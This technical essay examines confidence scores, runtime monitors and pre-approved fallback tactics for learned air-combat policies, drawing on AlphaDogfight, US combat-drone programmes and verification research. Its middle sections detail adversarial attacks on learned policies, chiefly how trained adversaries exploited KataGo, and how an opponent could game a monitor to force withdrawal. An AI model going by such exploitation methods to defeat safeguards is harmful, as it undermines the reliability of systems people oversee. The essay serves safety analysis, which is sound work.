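# Confidence reporting and fallback to pre-approved tactics for learned flight-control policies in air combat

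## Learned policies in air combat and the software around them

A learned policy is a neural network that maps what an aircraft senses to manoeuvre commands. Engineers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. Such networks have beaten expert fighter pilots in simulation and now fly fighter aircraft in tests. Engineers can measure how often a policy succeeds in the situations they have tried, but they cannot identify the situations in which it will fail by inspecting the network.

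Confidence reporting and fallback are two safeguards against such failures. Confidence reporting means computing a score during flight that estimates how reliable the policy currently is, and sending it to the supervisor, the human who gives the aircraft its tasks and can override it. A component called the monitor decides whether the policy may keep control. If it decides against this, a fallback behaviour replaces the policy's commands. Some fallbacks only keep the aircraft flying safely. A pre-approved tactic is a fallback that also has a tactical purpose, such as leaving the engagement on a set heading, and that people have reviewed and authorised before the flight.

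A monitor can trigger the fallback when the aircraft nears a flight limit, such as a minimum height, or when the policy's confidence score drops. Aircraft have flown with fallbacks triggered by flight limits, but there appears to be no public account of an aircraft flying with one triggered by a low confidence score.

### Reinforcement learning

Such a policy is usually trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. At each step the program receives a state, a list of numbers describing the current situation, and returns an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it to make the total reward over a whole run as high as possible. No one tells the program which actions are correct, so an engineer who wants a particular manoeuvre has to design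 the rewards so that performing it increases the total reward.

A policy that only repeats what has worked so far never finds anything better, so training has to keep some randomness in its choices. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, used a method called soft actor-critic, which writes this need into the goal itself. It searches for the policy with the highest expected total, over all steps, of

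r + α × H

where r is the reward for the step, H is the entropy of the policy in that state (how widely it spreads its probability over the possible actions), and α sets how much the spread counts. Where one action clearly earns more, the spread narrows. It is tempting to read a narrow spread as confidence, but a network can also produce one in a state unlike anything in its training, so the spread alone is poor evidence that the policy is right.

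For a fighter, the trial and error takes place in a simulator, because early policies fly into the ground and one training run takes tens of thousands of engagements. The resulting policy is fitted to the simulator, reward and opponents used in training.

### What an air-combat policy receives and commands

In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pitted such programs from eight finalist teams against each other in simulated F-16s. Each match was a one-on-one dogfight within visual range. An aircraft damaged its opponent without firing, by holding it inside a cone 2 degrees wide ahead of its own nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second fell linearly from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it sank below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck". A match still undecided after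 300 seconds was a draw.

PHANG-MAN, the Lockheed Martin agent that Pope and colleagues built, received its own aircraft's height, attitude, velocity, accelerations, control-surface positions, thrust and fuel. It also received the opponent's height, attitude and velocity, the distance and bearing to the opponent, and the change in many of these values over the last ten steps, a fifth of a second. The simulator supplied all of this without sensor noise. It also supplied the opponent's angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft, which a real aircraft would have to infer from its sensor data. The agent set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands 50 times per simulated second. These are the main inputs to the F-16's flight control system, so the agent's commands passed through no other tactical software.

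PHANG-MAN consists of three networks that can each fly the aircraft and a fourth, the policy selector, which chooses among them ten times a second. The control-zone policy works towards a position behind the opponent's tail where the opponent cannot shake it off. The aggressive shooter takes the most damaging shots, from any side, which leaves it somewhat exposed to counter-manoeuvres. The conservative shooter puts more weight on keeping a scoring position, even when the score is low, and evades more readily. Training took up to a month for the flying networks and up to a week for the selector, first against easy scripted opponents and then against a pool of thirty, as well as against copies of the agent.

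The simulator rewarded nothing but damage, and an untrained policy almost never lines up a shot by chance. Pope and colleagues therefore added rewards for things that fighter pilots value, such as closing from behind and staying out of the opponent's sights. The field calls this reward shaping. Their treatment of height shows its limits. Each network paid a penalty for flying low:

−4 × [1 − S(h)]

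Here h is the height in feet and S is a smooth step from 0 to 1, centred on 1,300 feet. The penalty is close to zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,200. But the selector also earned about 5 points for a time step with the opponent squarely in its sights, so a good enough shot could outweigh the penalty for flying low.

A policy trained to maximise a sum of rewards can trade one reward against another, so a penalty cannot strictly forbid any behaviour. Pope and colleagues played each version of their agent 300 times against three test opponents, and one early version lost seven of those matches by descending below the hard deck. The version they entered in the final lost none that way. Even if the 300 matches are treated as independent, zero such losses is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true rate of one in a hundred.

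Training also produced behaviour that nobody had specified. PHANG-MAN lost the championship final to an agent from the company Heron Systems, and in that match it tended to break off inside 800 feet while its opponent continued head-on. Pope and colleagues suspect this happened because they had multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten during training to give the shooter networks more practice at close range. The change seems to have made future position worth more than immediate damage.

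The team also found, unexpectedly, that identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors. At 50 steps a second, these differences sometimes grew enough to change which aircraft won. The team fixed this by truncating the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two. Anyone who tests a policy on one computer and then flies it on another faces the same problem.

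PHANG-MAN finished second overall and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. The pilot flew from a virtual-reality cockpit under the simulator's rules, so the score is strong evidence about that simulated contest, but we can infer little from it about flight with imperfect sensors. In the 300 evaluation matches, the same version won 191, drew 52 and lost 57, a good record that still leaves 109 matches in which a fallback might have helped.

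The policy selector is itself a trained network. It monitors the engagement and switches control to whichever of the three policies has the highest expected reward. It does not serve as a fallback, because it has no option for when none of the three is reliable.

### From the trials to Collaborative Combat Aircraft

DARPA set up the trials as a low-risk precursor to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to build trust in autonomous air combat. ACE later flew learned policies on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Its successor, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), moves from dogfights to engagements of several aircraft beyond visual range, first on crewed F-16 testbeds and then on an uncrewed aircraft, according to DARPA's programme page, *AIR*. The page lists problems that earlier work had avoided, including integrated sensors, deception, and uncertain knowledge of both the adversary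 and one's own side. PHANG-MAN, which had exact knowledge of the opponent, faced none of these. In September 2026 Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI-enabled systems and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the U.S. Air Force is buying to fly alongside crewed fighters. On 17 June 2026 it awarded production contracts for two types, the General Atomics FQ-42A and the Anduril FQ-44A (the prototypes are the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports a plan for at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and an eventual fleet of about 1,000.

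The U.S. Air Force separately buys mission autonomy software, which decides what the aircraft should do to carry out its task. The service's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names a pool of six suppliers: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money for a first six-month phase. The Air Force intends to keep one or two of them for a second phase and to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027.

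Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones* quotes Timothy Helfrich, the officer in charge of acquiring fighters and advanced aircraft, as saying in late September that the service was "getting close to our mission autonomy down select". The result had not been publicly announced as of 5 December 2026. The first phase, counted from the June awards, ends at about that time.

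D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in the air in early October. Shield AI says its Hivemind software carried out the pilot's directives. In November, the company announced that Hivemind had also flown several CCAs in formation using tactics for combat beyond visual range, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. Both CCA types have now launched missiles at digital targets and were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

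These accounts call the software artificial intelligence without specifying which parts are trained networks and which are hand-written rules, so a CCA may not fly the way PHANG-MAN did. The fallback problem arises to the extent that a learned policy issues the commands.

### Where a fallback can sit

The Air Force can buy aircraft and software separately because it owns the standard that connects them, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). The standard divides the software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy belongs to the aircraft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Helfrich described it as "just the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". It handles basic or preplanned operations, and *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, from the same magazine,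 gives take-off, keeping to a flight path and landing as examples. Mission autonomy connects to flight autonomy through a standard interface. When a human operator orders a take-off, the mission autonomy passes on the instruction and the flight autonomy carries it out.

A flight in February 2026 showed that this division lets an aircraft change the source of its commands in the air. A YFQ-44A flew under Shield AI's Hivemind and then, without landing, under Anduril's Lattice software, which by Anduril's account completed the same test points. A fallback needs the same ability. But the February change was a planned step in a test, while a fallback has to take over in the middle of an engagement, at an unplanned moment, and possibly with the aircraft in a steep turn near the ground.

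The mission software's commands have to pass through the interface, so a monitor placed there can check them and either let them through or replace them without access to the network that produced them. The software on the aircraft's side also stays the same when the mission software changes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Shield AI and Collins can update their products without worrying about the safety of the aircraft, because the flight software is already settled. Reviewers could likewise approve a fallback on the aircraft's side once and keep it through many updates of the policy.

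The confidence envelope, the stated set of conditions in which evidence supports relying on the policy, applies to only one version of one network. When the network is retrained, the old evidence no longer describes it. A designer can therefore settle the fallback behaviour early but has to redo the work on confidence with every release.

Leaving everything to the flight autonomy also has a tactical drawback. Holding a flight path is a sensible default over an empty range but a poor one with an opponent close behind. To leave an engagement well, the software needs the opponent's position, and that information is mostly on the mission side. One compromise is a small, separately approved module that receives the tactical picture but contains no learned policy. Another is a preplanned departure route in the flight autonomy, with the monitor controlling only when it starts. The A-GRA architecture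 leaves room for a fallback, but the published descriptions cited here don't include either of these options or a confidence score.

Settled flight software can also contain faults, and a fallback that runs on it inherits them. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026, and test flights of the type resumed about six weeks later with a software fix.

### What a fallback protects

"Safe" can refer to the aircraft, the rules its users have set, or the outcome of the engagement. A fallback that improves safety in one of these senses may not improve it in the others, and may even reduce it.

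Protecting the aircraft, which means keeping it from hitting the ground or another aircraft, has by far the most engineering behind it. The danger can be described physically by height, speed, distance and available turn, whoever the opponent is, so engineers can calculate how late a pull-up may begin. Pope and colleagues note that the autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems in service use deterministic, rule-based methods, and a monitor can be built with the same methods. Run time assurance, in which a monitor watches an untrusted controller and changes or replaces its commands to keep the system safe, developed around problems like these.

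The users' rules are limits that people impose for reasons beyond physics, such as the boundaries of a range, a minimum height well above the terrain, a minimum distance between aircraft in training, or a ban on certain shots. A monitor can check many of them as numerical limits. Others, like a rule to attack only what the supervisor has assigned, depend on correct identification, and a monitor that uses the same sensors as the policy can make the same identification error.

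Leaving a rule out of training also affects the tactics a policy learns. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, an aircraft lost health only when its opponent aimed at it accurately or when it flew below the hard deck. No scoring rule limited how close two aircraft could pass, and PHANG-MAN beat the human pilot partly with aggressive head-on shots. Pope and colleagues themselves rule out such tactics when self-preservation is paramount.

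The outcome of the engagement is whether the aircraft wins, survives, or at least does what its side needed. Designers have the least engineering to draw on here, because no fixed boundary separates good states from bad ones, and a position that wins against one opponent can lose against another. Monitoring flight limits doesn't help, since a policy can lose a fight while staying well within all of them. A confidence score would therefore be most useful here, but the fallback is also hardest to defend, because breaking off gives up whatever chance the policy still had and turning away may expose the aircraft to a shot. A timely pull-up nearly always helps when the danger is the ground, but when it is an opponent, the designer has to show that the fallback does better than the doubtful policy it replaces.

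### A running example

An imagined flight illustrates these questions. An uncrewed wingman, a jet of roughly the CCA type, takes part in a training engagement on a military range. A learned policy in the jet's mission autonomy issues manoeuvre commands, and its flight autonomy carries them out. The supervisor is a pilot in a crewed fighter some distance away, much as the F-22 pilot was in October 2026, and is busy flying that fighter. The opponent is another crewed aircraft. All weapons are simulated, so neither aircraft fires anything, and a computer scores the shots.

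The range has side boundaries, a floor of 5,000 feet above the ground, and a rule that aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart. In its one pre-approved tactic, the wingman stops attacking, turns to a set heading away from the opponent, climbs to a set height and tells the supervisor it has done so.

On a practice range, failing to protect the aircraft, the range rules or the outcome of the engagement has clearly different consequences. The ground and the other aircraft are real, and so is the person in the opposing cockpit, so a failure to protect the aircraft can kill. Breaking a range rule ends the exercise and starts an inquiry. Losing an engagement affects only a score. A range is therefore a reasonable place to try a fallback triggered by low confidence, because a false alarm wastes a practice fight and a missed alarm loses one, as long as the separate protections for the aircraft still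 work.

The opposing pilot may try anything the range rules allow and need not fly like any opponent the policy trained against.

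## Why an opponent makes a learned policy hard to bound

Bounding a policy means stating a limit on how badly it can behave and showing that the limit holds in every situation it may meet. For the imagined wingman, one bound would be that it never descends below the range floor, and another would be that it loses at most one engagement in a hundred. Engineers establish such limits for ordinary flight software by writing down what the software must do, then proving or testing that it does so under the conditions of use. Each of these steps is difficult for a learned combat policy, and an opponent who can look for the policy's weak points makes most of them harder.

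### Correct tactics have no written specification

A safety proof needs an exact definition of safety, and *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives a common one for systems controlled by neural networks. The engineer names a set of goal states and, for each moment, a set of forbidden states. The system counts as safe if every run from the permitted starting states eventually reaches a goal state and never enters a state that is forbidden at that moment.

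The range floor fits this form well because every state below 5,000 feet is forbidden, but tactics are harder to express this way. An engineer could name "behind the opponent and within range" as the goal, but no policy can reach it from every start against every opponent, since an equally capable opponent is trying to do the same. A commander would like to know whether a given turn was the best one available, and no document specifies the best turn for every combination of position, speed and fuel. Fighter doctrine gives partial guidance. Pope and colleagues built some of it into their rewards, and their agent still took risky head-on shots.

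Exploitability, a measure from game theory, can be used to judge a policy without a list of right moves. It is the amount that the best possible opponent gains against the policy beyond what that opponent would gain against perfect play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that researchers can compute it exactly only for small games, which excludes Go with its roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. In larger games, they train an opponent against the policy and record how often it wins. A high win rate shows that the policy is at least that exploitable, but a low one doesn't certify that the policy is good, because a better opponent may still exist.

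### What proofs about neural networks cover

Where an exact specification does exist, a proof has to follow the aircraft and the network together, because each command changes the state from which the network computes the next one. This is the closed loop. Akinwande and colleagues write one step of it as

next x = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε) × δ

Here x is the state, u(x) is the network's command, B describes how commands act on the vehicle, F is the rest of the physics, ε is any disturbance from an allowed set, and δ is the length of the step. A verification tool starts from a set of states, usually defined by a range for each variable, such as a height between 8,000 and 8,200 feet, and computes where the system could be after each step up to a fixed horizon.

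The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing those sets exactly is intractable when the physics is nonlinear and the controller is a neural network. The tools therefore compute a larger set that contains every reachable state. If this set contains no forbidden states, the proof is complete. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft may be unable to reach them. Each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set, so the excess tends to grow with the horizon. An engineer can limit the excess by starting from a smaller box of states, but the proof then covers fewer situations.

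This works only for small systems. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a standard test case, a quadrotor modeled with six state variables and linear equations of motion, whose controller has two layers of 32 neurons. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly friendly competition in verifying neural-network controllers, in which five tools worked on 12 benchmark problems. The 2026 edition had four tools and 12 problems.

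In September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues still described scalability as the central obstacle, and said the best available tools could not handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems. Some tools translate the physics and the network into one large optimisation problem, which is precise but unmanageable for large networks. Others push sets of states forward step by step, which is faster but loses too much precision. Akinwande and colleagues' method splits a problem that is too hard into smaller ones, bounds each on graphics processors, and stops when every piece passes or one yields a real counterexample. They report significant improvements over earlier tools.

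Verifying a network outside the control loop already scales to large networks. For the wingman, this verification might prove that a small error in measured distance never turns a gentle turn command into a violent one. Such a proof is useful, but it gives no information about where the aircraft ends up.

An opponent adds a difficulty that faster tools won't remove. The opponent's choices have to go into the disturbance ε in the equation above, and a proof against any opponent has to cover every manoeuvre the opposing aircraft can fly. An aircraft at 250 metres a second that can pull 6 g could, by turning hard left or right, be anywhere across a width of about 1.3 kilometres after five seconds. That is wider than the longest scoring distance in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which was 3,000 feet, or about 900 metres. At PHANG-MAN's 50 commands a second, a tool would have to track all those possibilities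 through 250 decisions, and the resulting set would include both winning and losing positions. Proofs are more promising for short-term questions about the aircraft's own motion, such as whether it can still avoid the floor in the next few seconds.

### Simulation differs from flight

A proof about F covers only the equations an engineer wrote down, and a test in simulation has the same limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) tabulates 22 studies and lists no radar model for 11 of them. Several of the others assume that the opponent is always visible and use radar only for locking on and guiding missiles. The more careful ones give the agent a forward-facing radar with errors that grow with distance, or a limited range and a detection cone. Many studies also pit identical aircraft against each other. Money and effort can fix some of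 this, but Pierron and Lahire note that the performance of military radars is typically classified, so open researchers cannot check their sensor models against real radars.

One remedy is to train the controller in a simulator that is deliberately wrong in many ways. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) does this for small uncrewed aircraft with a second network that learns to upset the controller. The two networks train in turns, each against a frozen copy of the other, and one's gain is the other's loss. The resulting controller should tolerate the kinds of error the second network could produce. Kinds of error that were never put into the simulator remain, and only flight tests can reveal them.

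In air combat, the gap between simulation and reality extends to the opponent's behaviour. Writing in Aerospace America, Lee, Breau and Erhardt (a drone specialist, an F-16 pilot and a computer scientist) expect that training simulations will fail to reflect the complexity of real aerial combat, and they call measuring trustworthiness there "more art than science". Engineers can estimate the percentage error in a wind-tunnel model of an aircraft, but it is much harder to do the same for a simulated enemy pilot.

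### The opponent chooses the situations

Suppose the wingman's policy loses only in one unusual geometry, where it always turns the wrong way. Ordinary opponents produce that geometry in 0.1 per cent of engagements, so the policy loses about one engagement in 1,000. If a different opponent learns to create that geometry in 90 per cent of engagements, the policy loses 90 per cent of them, even though the policy, its software and its test record are unchanged.

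The general rule is a sum over situations s:

failure rate = Σ P(s) × f(s)

Here f(s) is the chance that the policy fails in situation s, and P(s) is how often s arises. f is a property of the policy, but P depends largely on the opponents, so a test record measures the sum only for the opponents used in the tests. Testers who run more engagements against the same opponents estimate the 0.1 per cent more precisely but learn nothing about the 90 per cent. They may also miss the weak spot entirely. It has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 ordinary engagements, and would have a 74 per cent chance of never appearing in 300, the number of matches Pope and colleagues used to evaluate each version of their agent.

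Any machine performs worse in the worst case than on average, but an opponent, unlike weather or wear, searches for the worst case. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) measured how much difference this search makes. The study blocked some of the moves available to game-playing agents, many of them trained on small poker games, either at random or at moments that an adversary had learned to pick. The adversary's choices did 2.2 times as much damage as random blocking in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a version with 5,531 states. The agents did not recover with further training.

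An opponent may not have to maneuver to create a geometry in which the policy is weak. The policy acts on sensor data, so a decoy, jamming or a false navigation signal can make it respond to a situation that doesn't exist. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) treats such attacks on drones as a shift in the policy's observations away from those it trained on.

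Self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself, can leave weaknesses for a new opponent to exploit, even though the copies also search for them. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a policy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, policies tend to specialise against their current opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, as *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Developers respond by keeping a pool of past versions and training more often against the harder ones, which helps but can still leave large weaknesses. *FightLadder* (2024) tested policies trained by several such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter, freezing each policy and training a fresh opponent against it. The fresh opponent won about 94 per cent of matches against policies trained in a league,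 the most elaborate kind of pool.

The results are mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, became steadily harder to exploit as its self-play continued. An opponent trained to exploit a late version gained only about a quarter of a unit per round. That result comes from a reduced, three-player version of the game, where self-play can cover a larger share of the possible situations.

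### Adversarial policies against Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave and colleagues first showed that an opponent can learn to beat a fixed policy without becoming good at the game. The policies controlled simulated human-like bodies in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks, and the opponents won through movements that threw them off. Training the opponents took less than 3 per cent of the time spent training the original policies, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack*. The original policies played below human level, however, so it may be that only weak policies can be exploited this way.

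Wang and colleagues then tried the strongest opponent they could find, KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than the best humans. Its network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates its chance of winning from the current position. Before moving, KataGo normally also searches through many possible continuations.

The researchers let their adversary run KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved, because an adversary learns little from losing every game.

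The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to end the game too early under the formal scoring rules. Training this adversary used 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule against ending the game early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and it won by a different method, leading KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole ring. The second adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired program without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is already enough search for it to play well above human strength. Training the second adversary used about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

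Amateur players beat this adversary. It wins against KataGo by bringing about positions that KataGo evaluates wrongly, and it has no general skill at Go. The method does not require a computer's precision. A Go expert among the researchers learned it by studying the adversary's games and, playing unaided, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

The most important finding for a confidence score is that, in the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate dropped just before the capture, often one move before. A fallback triggered by that estimate would have started too late to save the game.

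KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the retrained program, and it began winning again, taking 47 per cent of games with a slightly different form of the same trap.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), which appears to be the newest study of this kind on Go. The first was extra training on hand-made ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns to improve. The third was a new Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's kind of network, in case KataGo's architecture was the cause of the weakness. Against each defence, they could train a new adversary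 that won a large share of its games.

| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
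| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different adversaries with different amounts of training, so the order of the percentages means little. Retraining to defend against a known, fixed adversary took little compute and worked almost completely, and after the nine rounds the defender beat every earlier adversary. Retraining also made new attacks harder. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained from an early starting point beat the nine-round defender in 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096.

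The retrained networks did not learn the general idea. They handled the forms of the ring trap they had met but failed on variants, though the traps all look alike to a human and a novice can learn to avoid them from a few words of explanation. Training against the latest version of KataGo at the end of 2023 also exposed an unrelated weakness, in which the program gives away two stones for no benefit. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck in their nine rounds, taking 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

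### From Go to aircraft

No published study appears to have trained an opponent to beat a fixed air-combat agent. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) reports one of the nearest tests, in which agents trained by self-play fought an unfamiliar opponent 1,000 times from random starting positions with noisy sensing. The best agent won 758 fights, lost 109 and drew the rest. But the opponent had not trained against these agents, so the figure describes an average case. PHANG-MAN's record has the same limitation. The human pilot who lost 0–5 also had too few fights to explore the agent's behavior much.

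There are good reasons to expect the Go result to apply partly to air combat. The training methods are related, and the experiments with simulated bodies show that exploitable weaknesses also occur in continuous movement. Lack of skill doesn't explain KataGo's failure, since it was far better at Go than any existing policy is known to be at air combat. Search reduced the adversaries' success, but a policy that issues a command every fiftieth of a second has little time to search. The most comparable Go result is therefore the one without search, where the adversary won every game.

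Other differences favour the aircraft. The Go adversary could query KataGo's network as often as it liked, while an air force would try to keep its policy secret. Without that access the attack was much weaker. The adversary trained on KataGo won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Secrecy can fail, however, if an opponent captures an aircraft or meets the same policy many times, as pilots on a training range do, and the human expert won without any access to the network's outputs. Physics also limits the opponent, who cannot arrange two aircraft as freely as a player places stones, and an approach that needs exact timing may not survive wind and sensor error. Wang and colleagues also found that different versions of KataGo had partly different weaknesses, so frequent updates may make what an opponent has learned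 obsolete, but they may also invalidate the defender's own evidence about the policy.

A designer should therefore assume that a learned combat policy has weak spots that a determined opponent can find. How often a real opponent could force the policy into one is unknown, and the 90 per cent in the worked example is only an illustration. Researchers could test this in simulation with existing methods.

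### The Æther critique and two replies

*Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct published case against relying on such policies. The article, written by four Air Force officers with flight-test and drone experience for the Air University journal *Æther*, argues that three problems stand in the way of autonomous combat aircraft. It describes them as core limits of the technology that time and money will not necessarily remove.

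They start with perception, writing that pilots never receive a clean picture of the battle. Displays show friendly aircraft as enemies, show tracks where nothing is flying, and miss aircraft that are there. Neither of the contests they cite tested perception. The AlphaDogfight agents were given perfect information, and in the later X-62A dogfights the opposing aircraft continuously transmitted its own position.

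No training set contains the situations of a future war. American aircraft have rarely shot down crewed fighters in recent decades. The last two documented cases were in 1999 and 2017, and much of the existing data is classified or out of date. Simulation can produce more data, but only from variables that someone already knows about.

Browne and colleagues give two examples of adversarial vulnerability: stickers that made an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit, and small changes to radar images that caused targets such as tanks to be misidentified up to 64 per cent of the time. They add that systems under attack often report high confidence in their wrong answers. The KataGo experiment supports this claim, but they misreport who won the games. They say amateur players beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, but the trained adversary achieved that result.

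The article's argument from other industries has held up less well. It states that Waymo had yet to deploy driverless cars successfully. By November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, and the company calculated that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Perception in a messy environment is evidently more tractable than the article suggests. But other road users rarely study a car's software to make it crash, so Waymo's record has little bearing on the adversarial problem.

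One reply to the critique is that human pilots cannot be bounded either. No one has a proof of how badly a qualified pilot can fly, and pilots fall for deception, yet air forces send them into combat on the strength of training, check flights and experience. This is a fair objection to anyone who demands proof from software alone, but the two cases are not equal, because every aircraft with the same version of a policy has the same weak spot. An opponent who found it once could use it against the whole fleet until the next update. Pilots differ, so a trick that works on one may fail on another, and a pilot who survives it can warn the squadron that evening. Browne and colleagues put most weight on a pilot's ability to notice that he or she doesn't understand the situation, and to look for more information or take less risk. They call this ability distinctly human, and confidence reporting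 is an attempt to build a limited version of it.

Engineers can still bound what the aircraft does without bounding the network. If a monitor blocks every command that would take the wingman below the altitude floor or across the range boundary, the proof need only cover the monitor, the fallback, the aircraft's motion and the safe set, which is the set of states from which recovery is still possible. The first three are far simpler than the policy. Lee, Breau and Erhardt describe a similar Air Force approach that builds on predictable, preprogrammed behaviours and lets a pilot turn a drone's autonomy up or down.

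This works best for the floor and the boundary, which do not move. The 500-foot separation is harder because the monitor needs the other aircraft's position and has to allow for anything that aircraft might do. Such limits do not address the weak spot in the worked example, which can lie entirely inside the range, at a safe height and a legal distance.

A monitor that recognised the weak spot itself would help, but an opponent could still use the weak spot to make the wingman withdraw. If the monitor caught four in five cases early enough, forced losses would fall from 90 per cent of engagements to 18 per cent, and the wingman would withdraw in another 72 per cent. That would be enough for an opponent who only wanted it out of the way. Catching four in five is also a demanding assumption if the monitor relies on the policy's own estimate of success, since KataGo's estimate stayed above 99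 per cent through most of the games it lost.

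## Stating the confidence envelope and detecting when the aircraft leaves it

If a monitor cannot rely on the policy's own estimate of success, it can instead compare the conditions in the air with a confidence envelope that engineers write before the flight. For a variable such as height, the monitor compares one measurement with one limit. Nobody can write a limit for the opponent's style of flying, so the monitor has to estimate how far the situation differs from the training data.

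### The operational design domain

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, already asks for something similar. Under its guidance, the developer of a machine-learning component defines an operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions in which the component is designed to work as intended. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) explains how engineers allocate the aircraft's operational domain down through the layers of the design, so that each system and component gets its own ODD. For instance, the imagined wingman has to taxi, take off and land, but the ODD for its learned policy needs to cover only the engagement.

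A confidence envelope can differ from an ODD because it describes what the evidence supports rather than what the designers intended. If a team designs a policy for two opponents but has tested it against only one, an engagement with two is inside the ODD but outside the envelope. Training data can also fall outside the ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked 12,212 synthetic images from a dataset for training networks to detect runways and found that only 64 per cent lay inside the ODD for that task.

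EASA's guidance is for civil aircraft. It gives developers no further instructions on how to define these domains, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which introduces a table format for the purpose.

### Writing an envelope

Defining the confidence envelope starts with listing every variable that could affect how well the policy performs. For air combat, these include height, speed, the distance and angles between the aircraft, the delay and error in sensor data, and the number and type of aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques* points out that learned air-combat agents usually perform worse as noise increases, so sensor quality belongs on the list. The shape of the permitted area also belongs there but is easy to overlook. A policy trained in large rectangular areas may have learned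 how close to a straight boundary it can start a turn, but its training did not include a corner that juts into the airspace, as in an L-shaped range.

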